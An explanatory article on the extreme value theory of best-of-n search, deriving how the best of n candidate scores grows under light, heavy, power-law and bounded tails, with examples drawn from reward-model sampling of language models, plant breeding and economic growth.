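# How fast the best of n candidates grows under light, heavy and bounded tails

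## What the best of n candidates is and what a tail is

Best-of-n search draws n options at random, gives each a numerical score, and keeps the one that scores highest. For example, a program might ask a language model the same question 16 times, have a second model rate each answer numerically, and return the answer with the highest rating. More answers take more computing time, so how many to request depends on how much the best score rises when n grows tenfold, from 16 to 160 and then to 1,600.

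How fast the best score grows with n depends on how the scores are distributed, mainly at the very top of the distribution. A tenfold increase in n multiplies the best score by a constant factor for some distributions, and for others adds a constant amount or an amount that slowly shrinks. If the scores have a ceiling, the gain soon becomes negligible. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest of many random quantities, classifies these cases.

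The sixteen-answer program is close to a real experiment. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for models that rate answers (reward models), researchers generated sixteen answers to each prompt with one language model and ranked them with each of 113 reward models. They then measured how well the top-ranked answers did on seven tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The general procedure is called best-of-n sampling. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) define it as generating n responses to a prompt independently, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the highest-scoring one. Part of its appeal is that it doesn't change the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers fit language models to human preferences, describes it as a Monte Carlo search (a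 search by random sampling) that needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

The same kind of search occurs outside language models. A plant breeder, for example, might raise n seedlings from a cross and propagate the highest-yielding one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares methods for computing the average best of n draws, lists breeding among the uses of that number, along with sports and manufacturing. Economists have applied the idea to invention. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) treats a new technique as a recipe made from existing ingredients, with a randomly drawn productivity, and assumes that people use only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes may well be useless, and Jones repeats a remark credited to George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Useless recipes do no harm in this model because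 the search keeps only the best one.

### The distribution of the best score

A candidate is one option that the search draws, such as an answer, a seedling or a recipe. The search ranks candidates by a number called the score. The score may measure exactly what the searcher wants, or it may be a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure. For instance, a reward model's rating is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and one season's yield is a proxy for how a plant's descendants will perform. The discussion below concerns only the score.

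The distribution function F(x) is the probability that one draw scores x or less. The survival function, 1 − F(x), is the probability that one draw scores above x. M_n is the highest score among n candidates. It is random, so running the program twice with n = 16 will usually return two different best scores.

The distribution of M_n follows from F in one step. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) puts the argument, if the maximum lies below x then every one of the draws must lie below x too. The converse is just as plain. So the probability that the best score is at most x equals the probability that all n scores are at most x, and for independent draws that is F(x) multiplied by itself n times:

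P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

The probability that at least one candidate beats x is therefore 1 − F(x)^n.

Suppose each candidate is a throw of a fair die and its score is the number of spots. One throw gives five or less with probability F(5) = 5/6, so the chance that the best of n throws is a six is 1 − (5/6)^n. This is about 17% for one throw, 52% for four and 97% for twenty. Further throws can add very little after that, because the best score is almost certainly already six, the highest possible.

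The formula also gives a typical size for the best score, the median of M_n, which is the x that solves F(x)^n = 1/2. *Theory of Financial Risk*, a text on probability for finance, gives the median best of 10,000 draws as "only 6.3" when the draws fall off exponentially on both sides of zero, with density exp(−|x|)/2. That number is right if the unit is the standard deviation. In the units of the density itself, the median is about 8.9. Either way, the best of 10,000 draws is not very far out, because of the shape of this distribution's tail.

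All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that every candidate comes from the same distribution. This holds for a language model's repeated answers to one prompt, so Jacobson and colleagues give each prompt its own distribution function. Scores pooled from easy and hard prompts follow a mixture, and the highest scores may come almost entirely from a few of the prompts.

The second assumption is that the candidates are independent, so once F is known, one candidate's score gives no information about the others. Fresh samples from a language model satisfy this. Seedlings in neighbouring plots may not, since they share soil and weather, and neither may recipes with many ingredients in common. Jones leaves correlated candidates for future work, though he expects his results to hold if the correlation decays quickly. If all n candidates were copies of one another, the distribution of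 the best would be F(x) instead of F(x)^n, and increasing n would not improve the best score.

### Four kinds of upper tail

Raising F(x) to a high power brings it close to zero for all but the highest scores. If n = 1,000 and 99% of draws fail to beat a given score, then F(x) = 0.99, and the chance that the best of the thousand also fails to beat it is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 99.99% of draws fail to beat a score, the best of the thousand fails to beat it about 90% of the time. Two distributions could therefore agree on the lowest 99% of scores and still give quite different results for the best of 1,000.

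The upper tail is the behaviour of the survival function at these highest scores, and we can compare tails by how fast that function falls as x rises. The common kinds are light tails, heavy tails, power-law tails (a special kind of heavy tail) and the tails of bounded scores.

**Light tails.** The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail, and adult height roughly follows it. About 1 draw in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, 1 in 740 more than three, 1 in 32,000 more than four, and 1 in 3.5 million more than five. Each further standard deviation divides the probability by a larger factor, roughly 17, then 43, then 110. The exponential distribution describes the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. Its survival function falls more slowly, by the same factor of about 2.7 each time the score rises by an amount equal to the mean. A tail is light if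 the scores have no ceiling and the survival function falls at least as fast as some exponential.

A tail is **heavy** if its survival function falls more slowly than every exponential. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is Gaussian, has a heavy tail. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. If a lognormal score has median 1 and its logarithm has standard deviation 1, about 1 draw in 94 exceeds 10, and about 1 in 730 exceeds 20. For an exponential score with mean 1, the figures are 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million.

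**Power-law tails.** The survival function falls like x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. Doubling the score always divides the survival function by 2 to the power α. If α is 2, scores above 20 are a quarter as common as scores above 10, and scores above 2,000 are a quarter as common as scores above 1,000. A smaller α means a heavier tail. For the lognormal, the factor grows with the score. In the example above, going from 10 to 20 divides the survival function by about 8, and going from 20 to 40 divides it by about 12.

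City populations are a standard example of a power law. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts them with human height. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Those ratios depend on both ends of the distribution, so comparing the largest value with the middle isolates the upper tail better. By Newman's figures, the record height of 272 cm is about one and a half times the typical 180 cm. He shows that the 2,700 American cities in his data average at most about 110,000 people, and New York's 8 million is more than seventy times that.

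**Bounded scores** cannot exceed a finite ceiling, called the endpoint x*. Examples are marks out of 100 and the share of tests that a piece of code passes. The simplest case is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where every value is equally likely and the survival function is 1 − x, so halving the distance to the ceiling halves the chance of a higher score.

These labels and the notation vary across the literature. Jones discusses the lognormal among the thin-tailed distributions, though he also calls its tail "slightly thick"; by the definition above it is heavy. Newman writes α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the exponent of the survival function. He reports that most power laws found in nature have a density exponent between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2 here.

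### How the best score grows

The table gives the growth law for four simple distributions and the average best score for three search sizes. "Log" means the natural logarithm. The first two Gaussian averages appear in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the other figures are calculated from F(x)^n.

| Distribution of scores | How the best of n behaves as n grows | Average best of 10 | Average best of 100 | Average best of 1,000 |
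|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | grows like √(2 log n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | grows like log n | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Power law (lowest score 1, tail index α = 2) | grows like n^(1/α), here √n | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 |
| Uniform (between 0 and 1) | gap to the ceiling shrinks like 1/n | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

For Gaussian scores, the first tenfold increase in n adds 0.97 to the best score and the second adds 0.73. For exponential scores, each adds about 2.3. Each tenfold increase multiplies the best power-law score by a little over 3, while the best uniform score can gain less than 0.01 more once n reaches 100. The formulas in the second column describe the trend for large n and can be quite inaccurate for small n. At n = 10, for example, √(2 log n) is 2.15, but the true Gaussian average is 1.54.

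Which row applies to a given search has to be determined empirically. Theoretical work on language models tends to use one representative distribution for each kind of tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the Gaussian for light tails, the Pareto distribution (a pure power law) for heavy tails and the beta distribution (a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1) for bounded scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies a reward model whose rating is the true quality of an answer plus a Gaussian error, and finds that the top rating grows like the square root of log n, as in the first row.

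How fast the best score grows also depends on the scale of the score. Taking the logarithm of every score preserves the rankings, so the search returns the same candidate, but it turns a pure power law into an exponential distribution and moves the search up one row in the table. Jacobson and colleagues go further and replace each reward by the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt would score lower, which makes any continuous distribution of scores uniform between 0 and 1. They do this because the usual training method teaches a reward model only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so raw ratings are not comparable across prompts. A breeder weighing grain can't rescale so freely, because a kilogram is worth about the same at the top of the range as in the middle. On a scale like that, a growth law measures a gain the searcher can use, but when the units are arbitrary,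 the growth with n partly reflects the choice of units.

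## How far into the distribution n draws reach, whatever the tail

Jacobson and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that a fresh answer would score lower. This probability is the candidate's rank, and the same step works for any search whose scores have a continuous distribution. The rank of the best of n candidates follows the same law whether the scores are Gaussian, power-law or bounded. The shape of the tail matters only when someone converts that rank back into a score.

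In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) arrange all possible outcomes from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. Drawing a candidate is then the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the outcome found there. For a continuous score, a candidate with score X sits at position F(X). Every position is equally likely, because F(X) is at most t exactly when X falls in the lowest share t of the distribution, which happens with probability t.

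A search of n candidates picks n random points and keeps the rightmost. One point lies at or below t with probability t, so the formula for the distribution of the best score becomes

P(F(M_n) ≤ t) = t^n

for t between 0 and 1.

### The share of the distribution above the best

Let S_n = 1 − F(M_n) be the share of the distribution that lies above the best score. It is also the chance that one more draw would beat the best so far. Applying F to the n scores gives n random points, which cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. By symmetry the gaps have the same average length, and S_n is the last gap, so its average is exactly 1/(n + 1). Integration gives the same answer, because P(S_n > s) = (1 − s)^n and the area under that curve from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1).

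An even shorter argument is that each of n + 1 independent candidates is equally likely to be the best, so the last one beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). In Jones's example, if Palo Alto has temperature data for K days and each day's temperature is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that today sets a new high is about 1/K.

On average, 5.9% of the distribution lies above the best of 16 answers. The figure is 0.62% for 160 answers and 0.062% for 1,600. The best of n beats a single fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% for n = 9, 99% for n = 99 and 99.9% for n = 999. Beirami and colleagues call this probability the win rate and prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when outcomes can tie.

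The average conceals a lot of variation between searches. For any m between 0 and n,

P(n·S_n ≥ m) = (1 − m/n)^n,

and the right-hand side tends to e^(−m) as n grows. In other words, n times the share above the best converges to an exponential variable with mean 1. Jones, who builds a theory of economic growth on this limit, proves it for continuous distributions in general, bounded ones included, and traces it back to work by Barton and David in 1959. The convergence is fast. The chance that more than 1/n of the distribution lies above the best is 34.9% for n = 10 and 36.8% for n = 1,000, which already matches the limit to that precision.

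For large n, the share of the distribution above the best candidate is between about 0.05/n and 3/n in nine searches out of ten. The ends of that range differ by a factor of almost 60, however large n is. If several people each run the same search with n = 1,000, one may well find a 1-in-300 candidate and another a 1-in-20,000 candidate. Raising n to 10,000 makes both results about ten times rarer.

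### The 1/n recipe

Since the share above the best is typically about 1/n, the best score is typically near the point where the survival function equals 1/n. This point is the characteristic value u(n), and it solves

1 − F(u(n)) = 1/n.

Each of the n candidates exceeds u(n) with probability 1/n, so on average exactly one of them does. Bovier derives the general rule behind the recipe in the lecture notes *Extreme values of random processes*. If the survival function at some score is g/n, the chance that the best of n stays at or below that score tends to e^(−g) as n grows. Setting g = 1 gives a chance of about 63% that the best score exceeds u(n). Setting g = log 2 gives the median of the best score, which lies slightly above u(n), where the survival function is about 0.69/n.

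Flood statisticians describe the same relation using a level's return period, which Oliveira, of the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, defines as the average number of trials until a maximum exceeds that level. If a river's highest water in a year has a 1/100 chance of exceeding some height, that height has a return period of 100 years. The "100-year flood" is u(100) for yearly maxima, and the chance of at least one such flood in a century is 63%.

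The exponential distribution gives the simplest example. With mean μ its survival function is e^(−x/μ). Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

u(n) = μ log n.

For a mean of 1, the characteristic values for n = 10, 100 and 1,000 are 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91. Compared with the true averages in the earlier table, the recipe comes out low by 0.63, 0.58 and 0.58. The gap settles down because an exponential score with mean 1 is just minus the logarithm of the share above it. That makes the best score −log S_n, or equivalently

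M_n = log n − log(n·S_n).

The first term is u(n). The second has almost the same distribution for every large n and averages 0.577, Euler's constant. The recipe therefore gives the right growth but underestimates the average best score by that constant. Nine times out of ten, the best score lies between log n − 1.1 and log n + 3.0.

When scores are discrete, the survival function falls in jumps and may never equal 1/n. In that case, u(n) is usually defined as the lowest score at which the function is 1/n or less. For a fair die, u(5) is 5 and u(10) is 6.

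### Changing the scale of the score

Replacing every score x with g(x), where g is strictly increasing, doesn't change which candidate wins or its rank. Taking logarithms, which turns a power law into an exponential distribution, is one example. The chance that g(X) exceeds g(x) is the chance that X exceeds x, so the characteristic value on the new scale is g(u(n)). But the growth law can change completely.

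A power-law score with lowest value 1 and tail index α has survival function x^(−α), so u(n) = n^(1/α). Its logarithm exceeds t when the score exceeds e^t, which has probability e^(−αt). The logarithm therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and the recipe gives it a characteristic value of (log n)/α. With α = 2 and n = 1,000, the characteristic values are 31.6 for the score and log 31.6 = 3.45 for its logarithm, which describe the same candidate on two scales. Making the search ten times larger multiplies the first value by 3.16 and adds 1.15 to the second.

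Jones uses the same kind of substitution to get from the exponential to the Weibull distribution. If x^β is exponentially distributed, the best x grows like (log n)^(1/β). With β = 2, that is the square root of log n, the Gaussian rate. The same set of candidates can therefore show any of these growth laws, depending on how their scores are transformed.

Medians and characteristic values carry over exactly from one scale to another, but averages do not. In the power-law example, the average best of 1,000 is 56.1, whose logarithm is 4.03, while the average logarithm of the best is 3.74. The two differ because a few very large winners raise the average on the original scale but have much less effect on the logarithmic scale.

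Tail shape therefore depends on the scale used to measure the score. We can't say whether the quality of a language model's answers has a heavy tail until we define a unit of quality. Sriraman and Block (2026) go further for reward models in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They doubt that there is a meaningful true reward beyond the ordering of the answers if we can observe only comparisons between pairs of answers.

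They therefore measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two sampled answers is better. Mean squared error is a poor choice because doubling every rating changes the error but never changes which answer wins. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also take for granted that ratings can be rescaled without changing the winner, and assume from the start that they are uniform between 0 and 1, which loses little generality. This is enough to work out which candidate a search returns, but not how much better that candidate is than an ordinary one.

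The invariance also depends on the selection rule. Khalaf and colleagues study a softer version of the search, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score) for some constant λ. With λ = 1 and two candidates scoring 1 and 2, this rule picks the better one 73% of the time. Tripling both scores raises that to 95%, whereas ordinary best-of-n always picks the better one on either scale. Rounding the scores can matter even for best-of-n, because rounding isn't strictly increasing and may give the best candidate the same score as another.

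### What a search can and cannot make likely

Suppose a single draw produces some particular option with probability p. It might be a correct proof of a hard theorem, or a seedling that resists a certain disease. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so it turns up at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This formula doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds under every tail. A heavier tail may make a rare option worth far more than the rest, but it doesn't change the chance of drawing it. While np is small, the probability of drawing the option at least once is close to np. It reaches 63% at about n = 1/p and 95% at about n = 3/p. If a language model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will include one about 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts 63% of the time and 30,000 attempts 95% of the time.

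The search can return the option only if it is among the candidates, and even then another candidate may score higher. So the probability that the search returns the option is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Best-of-n selection therefore cannot make any outcome, or any set of outcomes, more than n times as likely as a single draw does. If one answer in a million contains a dangerous error, the best of 1,000 contains such an error with probability at most 1 in 1,000, even if the score ranks those answers first. Sriraman and Block use this bound to limit the damage that a faulty reward model can do.

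For continuous scores the exact factor is known. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that the search multiplies the probability density of an outcome with score x by

n·F(x)^(n−1).

Taking the best of n draws multiplies the probability density at x by nF(x)^(n−1), which is the derivative of t^n at t = F(x). This factor is close to n at the very top of the distribution, where F(x) is close to 1, and falls quickly at lower percentiles. For n = 10, it is 3.9 at the 90th percentile and about 0.02 at the median. Only outcomes in the top 23% become more likely than in a single draw. For n = 1,000, only those in the top 0.7% do.

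### The relative entropy from a single draw

The n-fold bound describes the most extreme outcome. The relative entropy, or KL divergence, measures how far the search moves the whole distribution. The search multiplies each outcome's probability by some factor, and the relative entropy is the average logarithm of that factor over the outcomes the search returns. If the search returned an ordinary draw, every factor would be 1 and the relative entropy would be 0.

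For continuous scores the factor is n·F(x)^(n−1), so the relative entropy is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F(M_n). Since F(M_n) is the rightmost of n uniform points, the probability that −log F(M_n) exceeds t is the probability that all n points lie below e^(−t), which is e^(−nt). Hence −log F(M_n) is exponential with mean 1/n, and the relative entropy comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Relative entropy of best-of-n (nats) | In bits |
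|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.49 |

For large n, every tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats (the units that go with natural logarithms) to the relative entropy. The relative entropy of best-of-n is almost one nat below log n, because the winner lies outside the top 1/n of the distribution more than a third of the time. A search that kept drawing until it landed in the top 1/n would have a relative entropy of exactly log n. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling, notes that one might guess log n for best-of-n too, since it roughly takes the top 1/n. OpenAI also points out that the measure grows slowly, so best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the 10 nats that its reinforcement learning typically reached on tasks such as summarisation.

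The formula is exact only if no outcome can occur twice. Many papers on language models had stated it as a general equality, which Beirami and colleagues disproved with a two-outcome example. In it, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher score. The best of n is 1 with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so taking the best of n can at most double the probability of a 1, and the relative entropy never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. At n = 10 the relative entropy is 0.685, but the formula gives 1.40.

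In general the formula is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues also show that it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. This error is tiny for long answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be much too high for multiple-choice questions, because a single answer can have a large probability.

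Relative entropy can also be used to judge whether best-of-n is an efficient search. Of all distributions at a given relative entropy from a single draw, the one with the highest average score multiplies the probability of each score x by a factor proportional to e^(βx), for some positive β. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·F(x)^(n−1) instead. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous scores, the two distributions coincide only if the scores have a ceiling and their distances below it are exponentially distributed. Whether scores meet this condition again depends on their scale. Replacing each score by log F(x) satisfies it for any continuous distribution, so best-of-n always achieves the highest possible average of log F(x) for its relative entropy, though the searcher may care about a different scale.

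## Gaussian and other light tails: growth with the logarithm of n

A Gaussian score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 3.09 with probability one in a thousand, and 4.75 with probability one in a million. These are the characteristic values for searches of a thousand and a million candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the typical best score by only about 1.7 standard deviations.

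Two derivations explain this slow growth. One bounds the average best score from above and holds even when the candidates are correlated. The other uses the 1/n recipe, which is more precise but assumes independent draws.

### An upper bound that does not need independence

Suppose each of n scores X_1, …, X_n is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The bound uses the moment generating function, which is the average of e^(sX), where s is any positive number we choose. For a Gaussian score it equals e^(σ²s²/2). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives the full proof, which goes as follows.

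1. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Hence e^(s·E[M_n]) ≤ E[e^(s·M_n)], where E denotes the average.
2. The number e^(s·M_n) is the largest of the n positive numbers e^(s·X_i), so it is at most their sum.
3. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so E[e^(s·M_n)] ≤ n·e^(σ²s²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M_n] ≤ (log n)/s + σ²s/2.

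The last inequality holds for every positive s, so we can pick the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. That happens when the two terms are equal, at s = √(2 log n)/σ, and the result is

E[M_n] ≤ σ√(2 log n).

With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, choosing s = 1 gives a bound of 7.41 and s = 10 gives 5.69. The best choice, s = 3.72, gives a bound of 3.72. The true average for independent draws is 3.24.

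The proof doesn't assume that the scores are independent, since step 3 holds for dependent variables too. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) points out that the same proof works for any variables with Gaussian tails, whatever the dependence among them.

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives a version of the bound for other distributions. If m(s) is at least as large as every candidate's moment generating function, the average of e^(sX), then the average best score is at most (log n + log m(s))/s for any positive s. For exponential scores with mean 1, m(s) is 1/(1 − s) for s below 1, and the best s gives a bound of 10.2 at n = 1,000. The true average is 7.49, so the bound is rather loose. For a heavy tail, the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s, so the method gives no bound.

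An upper bound alone doesn't show that the best score really grows this fast. For independent Gaussian scores, *Representative Action Selection* also quotes a lower bound by Kamath:

E[M_n] ≥ σ√(log n)/√(π log 2).

This lower bound is about 48% of the upper bound, and it is exact for n = 2, where the better candidate averages 0.56σ. The average best of n independent candidates therefore lies between 48% and 100% of σ√(2 log n), so it grows at the rate √(log n).

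### Correlated candidates

When candidates are correlated, the average best score can be far below the bound. The simplest case is one where every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, and *The graph alignment problem* (2024) treats it by splitting each score into a shared part and a private part:

X_i = σ√ρ·Z_0 + σ√(1 − ρ)·Z_i,

where Z_0, Z_1, …, Z_n are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. It also averages zero. The average best score is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent candidates.

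Suppose half the variance in seedlings' yields comes from soil and weather they all share. The best of 1,000 then averages 2.29σ above the mean instead of 3.24σ. If the shared part accounts for 90% of the variance, it averages only 1.03σ above the mean. The best yield still grows like √(log n) in both cases, but with a smaller multiplier.

When n is large, no pattern of correlation among Gaussian scores can make the average best score much higher than it is under independence. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) shows this by comparing the upper bound for any Gaussian scores with the average for independent ones. The ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows.

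### Solving the 1/n recipe

To find the characteristic value u(n), we need the Gaussian survival function. It has no simple formula, but for large x it is close to the density divided by x. Writing Φ for the distribution function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

1 − Φ(x) ≈ e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)).

This is because the density a short distance t beyond x is about e^(−xt) times its value at x. The area under the tail is therefore close to the area under an exponential curve that starts at the same height and decays at rate x. Nobel shows that the true probability lies between 1 − 1/x² times this approximation and the approximation itself. At x = 3 these bounds are 0.00131 and 0.00148, and the true value is 0.00135.

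Setting the approximation equal to 1/n, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

x² = 2 log n − 2 log x − log 2π.

There is an x on both sides, so we solve the equation by successive guesses. For large n the term 2 log n is much bigger than the other two, which suggests x ≈ √(2 log n) as a first guess. Substituting this guess into 2 log x turns that term into log(2 log n), and the equation becomes

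x² ≈ 2 log n − log log n − log 4π.

The last step is to take the square root. When B is small compared with A, √(A − B) is close to √A − B/(2√A), so

u(n) ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)).

At n = 1,000 this gives 3.717 − 0.600 = 3.116, compared with the true value of 3.090. The correction shrinks slowly as n grows, from 0.78 at n = 10 to 0.49 at n = 1,000,000.

Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, prove that u(n)² lies between 2 log n − log(4π log n) and 2 log n for every n from 2 upwards. They also offer a more accurate formula. With L = log(n²/2π), it is

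u(n) ≈ √(L − log L + (log(2 log n + ½) − 2)/L).

At n = 1,000 this gives 3.0903, and the true value is 3.0902.

The average best score is a little higher than u(n), as it was for exponential scores, where the gap was Euler's constant times the mean. Just above u(n), a Gaussian tail looks like an exponential tail with mean 1/u(n), so the gap is roughly 0.577/√(2 log n). *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) proves this by showing that the average of the rescaled best score converges to Euler's constant. Adding the term gives a formula for the average itself:

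E[M_n] ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π − 1.154) / (2√(2 log n)).

### How far the simple formula overshoots

The best of n has density nΦ(x)^(n−1)φ(x), where φ is the density of a single score, so its exact average is the integral of x times that expression. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) shows how to evaluate such integrals numerically. The table compares the exact average with the formulas for σ = 1.

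| n | Exact average best | √(2 log n) | Overshoot | Formula for u(n) | Formula for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.37 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.12 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% | 4.77 | 4.88 |

The simple formula is about half a standard deviation too high over most of this range, which in a Gaussian tail corresponds to a large difference in n. The formula gives 3.72 for 1,000 candidates, but the average best score doesn't reach 3.72 until n is about 5,800. Even at ten billion candidates the formula gives 6.79, whereas *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the average at about 6.45. By the corrected formula, the overshoot doesn't fall to 1% until n is around 10^70. *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* concludes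 that people should stop using √(2 log n) to approximate the average unless n is enormous.

The simple formula √(2 log n) predicts differences in the average best score much better than it predicts the average itself. From 1,000 to 1,000,000 candidates, the exact average rises by 1.62 and the formula gives a rise of 1.54. If the scores are Gaussian, someone who has measured the best score at one search size could therefore use the formula to roughly estimate the gain from a larger search.

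The corrected formula for the average is accurate to within 0.1 throughout the table and to within 0.03 from n = 1,000 onwards. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) works out the next terms of the expansion. The remaining error, in units of 1/√(2 log n), shrinks only about as fast as (log log n)²/log n, and the distribution of the best score converges to its limiting shape just as slowly.

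For practical use there is an accurate shortcut. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the average by

(0.2069 log log n + 0.942)^4

for n between 2 and 100 million. This is within 0.01 of every exact value in the table. The fourth power of log log n eventually grows more slowly than √(log n), so the formula is a poor guide far outside that range.

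These figures apply to a Gaussian score with any mean and standard deviation once they are multiplied by the standard deviation and added to the mean. If seedlings yield 5 kg on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the best of 100 averages 6.25 kg and the best of 10,000 averages 6.93 kg. The simple formula gives 6.52 kg for the best of 100.

### Why the best score becomes more predictable

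For Gaussian scores, the best score varies less from one search to the next as n grows. The argument for this again uses the near-exponential shape of the tail just above u(n).

With σ = 1, the survival function at u(n) + t is about e^(−u(n)·t)/n when t is small. At the score u(n) + x/u(n), it is therefore about e^(−x)/n. By Bovier's rule, which converts a survival function of g/n into a probability of e^(−g), the chance that the best score stays at or below that point is about

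exp(−e^(−x)).

This is the distribution function of the Gumbel distribution, which has mean 0.577 and standard deviation π/√6, or about 1.28. So for large n the best Gaussian score behaves like

M_n ≈ u(n) + G/u(n),

where G is a Gumbel variable. The random part has a fixed distribution, but dividing by u(n) makes it smaller as the search grows. For a general σ, the standard deviation of M_n is about 1.28σ/√(2 log n).

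This approximation is good even for small searches. With σ = 1, it gives standard deviations of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.24 for n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, while a formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted to the true values gives 0.59, 0.35 and 0.25. Chen and Tyler (1999) discuss an earlier approximation by Pelli, who put the variance at π²/(12 log(n + 1)), which is the square of the expression above with n + 1 in place of n. They considered its accuracy limited, but the errors are only a few per cent. At n = 1,000, for example, it gives a standard deviation of 0.345, and the true figure is 0.351.

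In a worked example for the programming language R, Grossmann finds that the best of 1,000 Gaussian scores lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases. The same calculation gives 0.50 to 2.80 for n = 10 and 4.48 to 5.45 for n = 1,000,000. The ranges for a thousand and a million candidates don't overlap, so the larger search will almost always beat the smaller one. The range narrows slowly as n grows, and it takes more than 10,000 candidates to halve the standard deviation of the best score from its value at n = 10.

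When candidates' scores are correlated because they share a component, such as the effect of a bad season on every seedling, that component varies just as much however large n is. If half the variance is shared, the best of a million has a standard deviation of about 0.73σ, nearly three times the figure for independent candidates.

### Exponential scores

For exponential scores, we can find the average and spread of the best of n exactly. As an example, n Geiger counters start at the same moment, and each one's score is the time until its first click. These times are independent and exponential with a mean of 1 minute, and the best score is the longest time.

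With n counters waiting, clicks arrive n times as often as with one, so the first arrives after 1/n of a minute on average. That leaves n − 1 counters. An exponential wait has no memory: a counter that has been silent for a while is no closer to clicking than a fresh one. The next click therefore takes another 1/(n − 1) of a minute on average, and so on until a single counter remains, which takes a full minute on average. Adding up the stages gives

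E[M_n] = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This sum is the nth harmonic number, which is close to log n + 0.577. The error is about 1/(2n), so the approximation is within 0.05 at n = 10 and 0.005 at n = 100. For a million candidates, the average best score is 14.39. For scores with mean μ, the average best score is μ times as large.

The stages are independent, so their variances add too. An exponential wait with mean 1/k has variance 1/k², and the variance of the best score is

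1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

As n grows, this sum tends to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the standard deviation tends to 1.28. The standard deviation is already 1.24 at n = 10 and hardly changes after that, because a larger search adds only very short stages at the start, when many counters are still waiting. The long final stages, which cause most of the variation, are the same for every n.

An exponential score with mean 1 also has standard deviation 1. The best of a million such scores averages 13.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for Gaussian scores.

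### Tails of the form exp(−x^p)

The exponential and the Gaussian belong to a larger family. Suppose the survival function is exp(−x^p) for positive x, with p at least 1. Setting it equal to 1/n gives x^p = log n, so

u(n) = (log n)^(1/p).

This is Jones's growth law for the Weibull distribution. For p = 2, it matches the leading term for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√2, and larger p gives slower growth.

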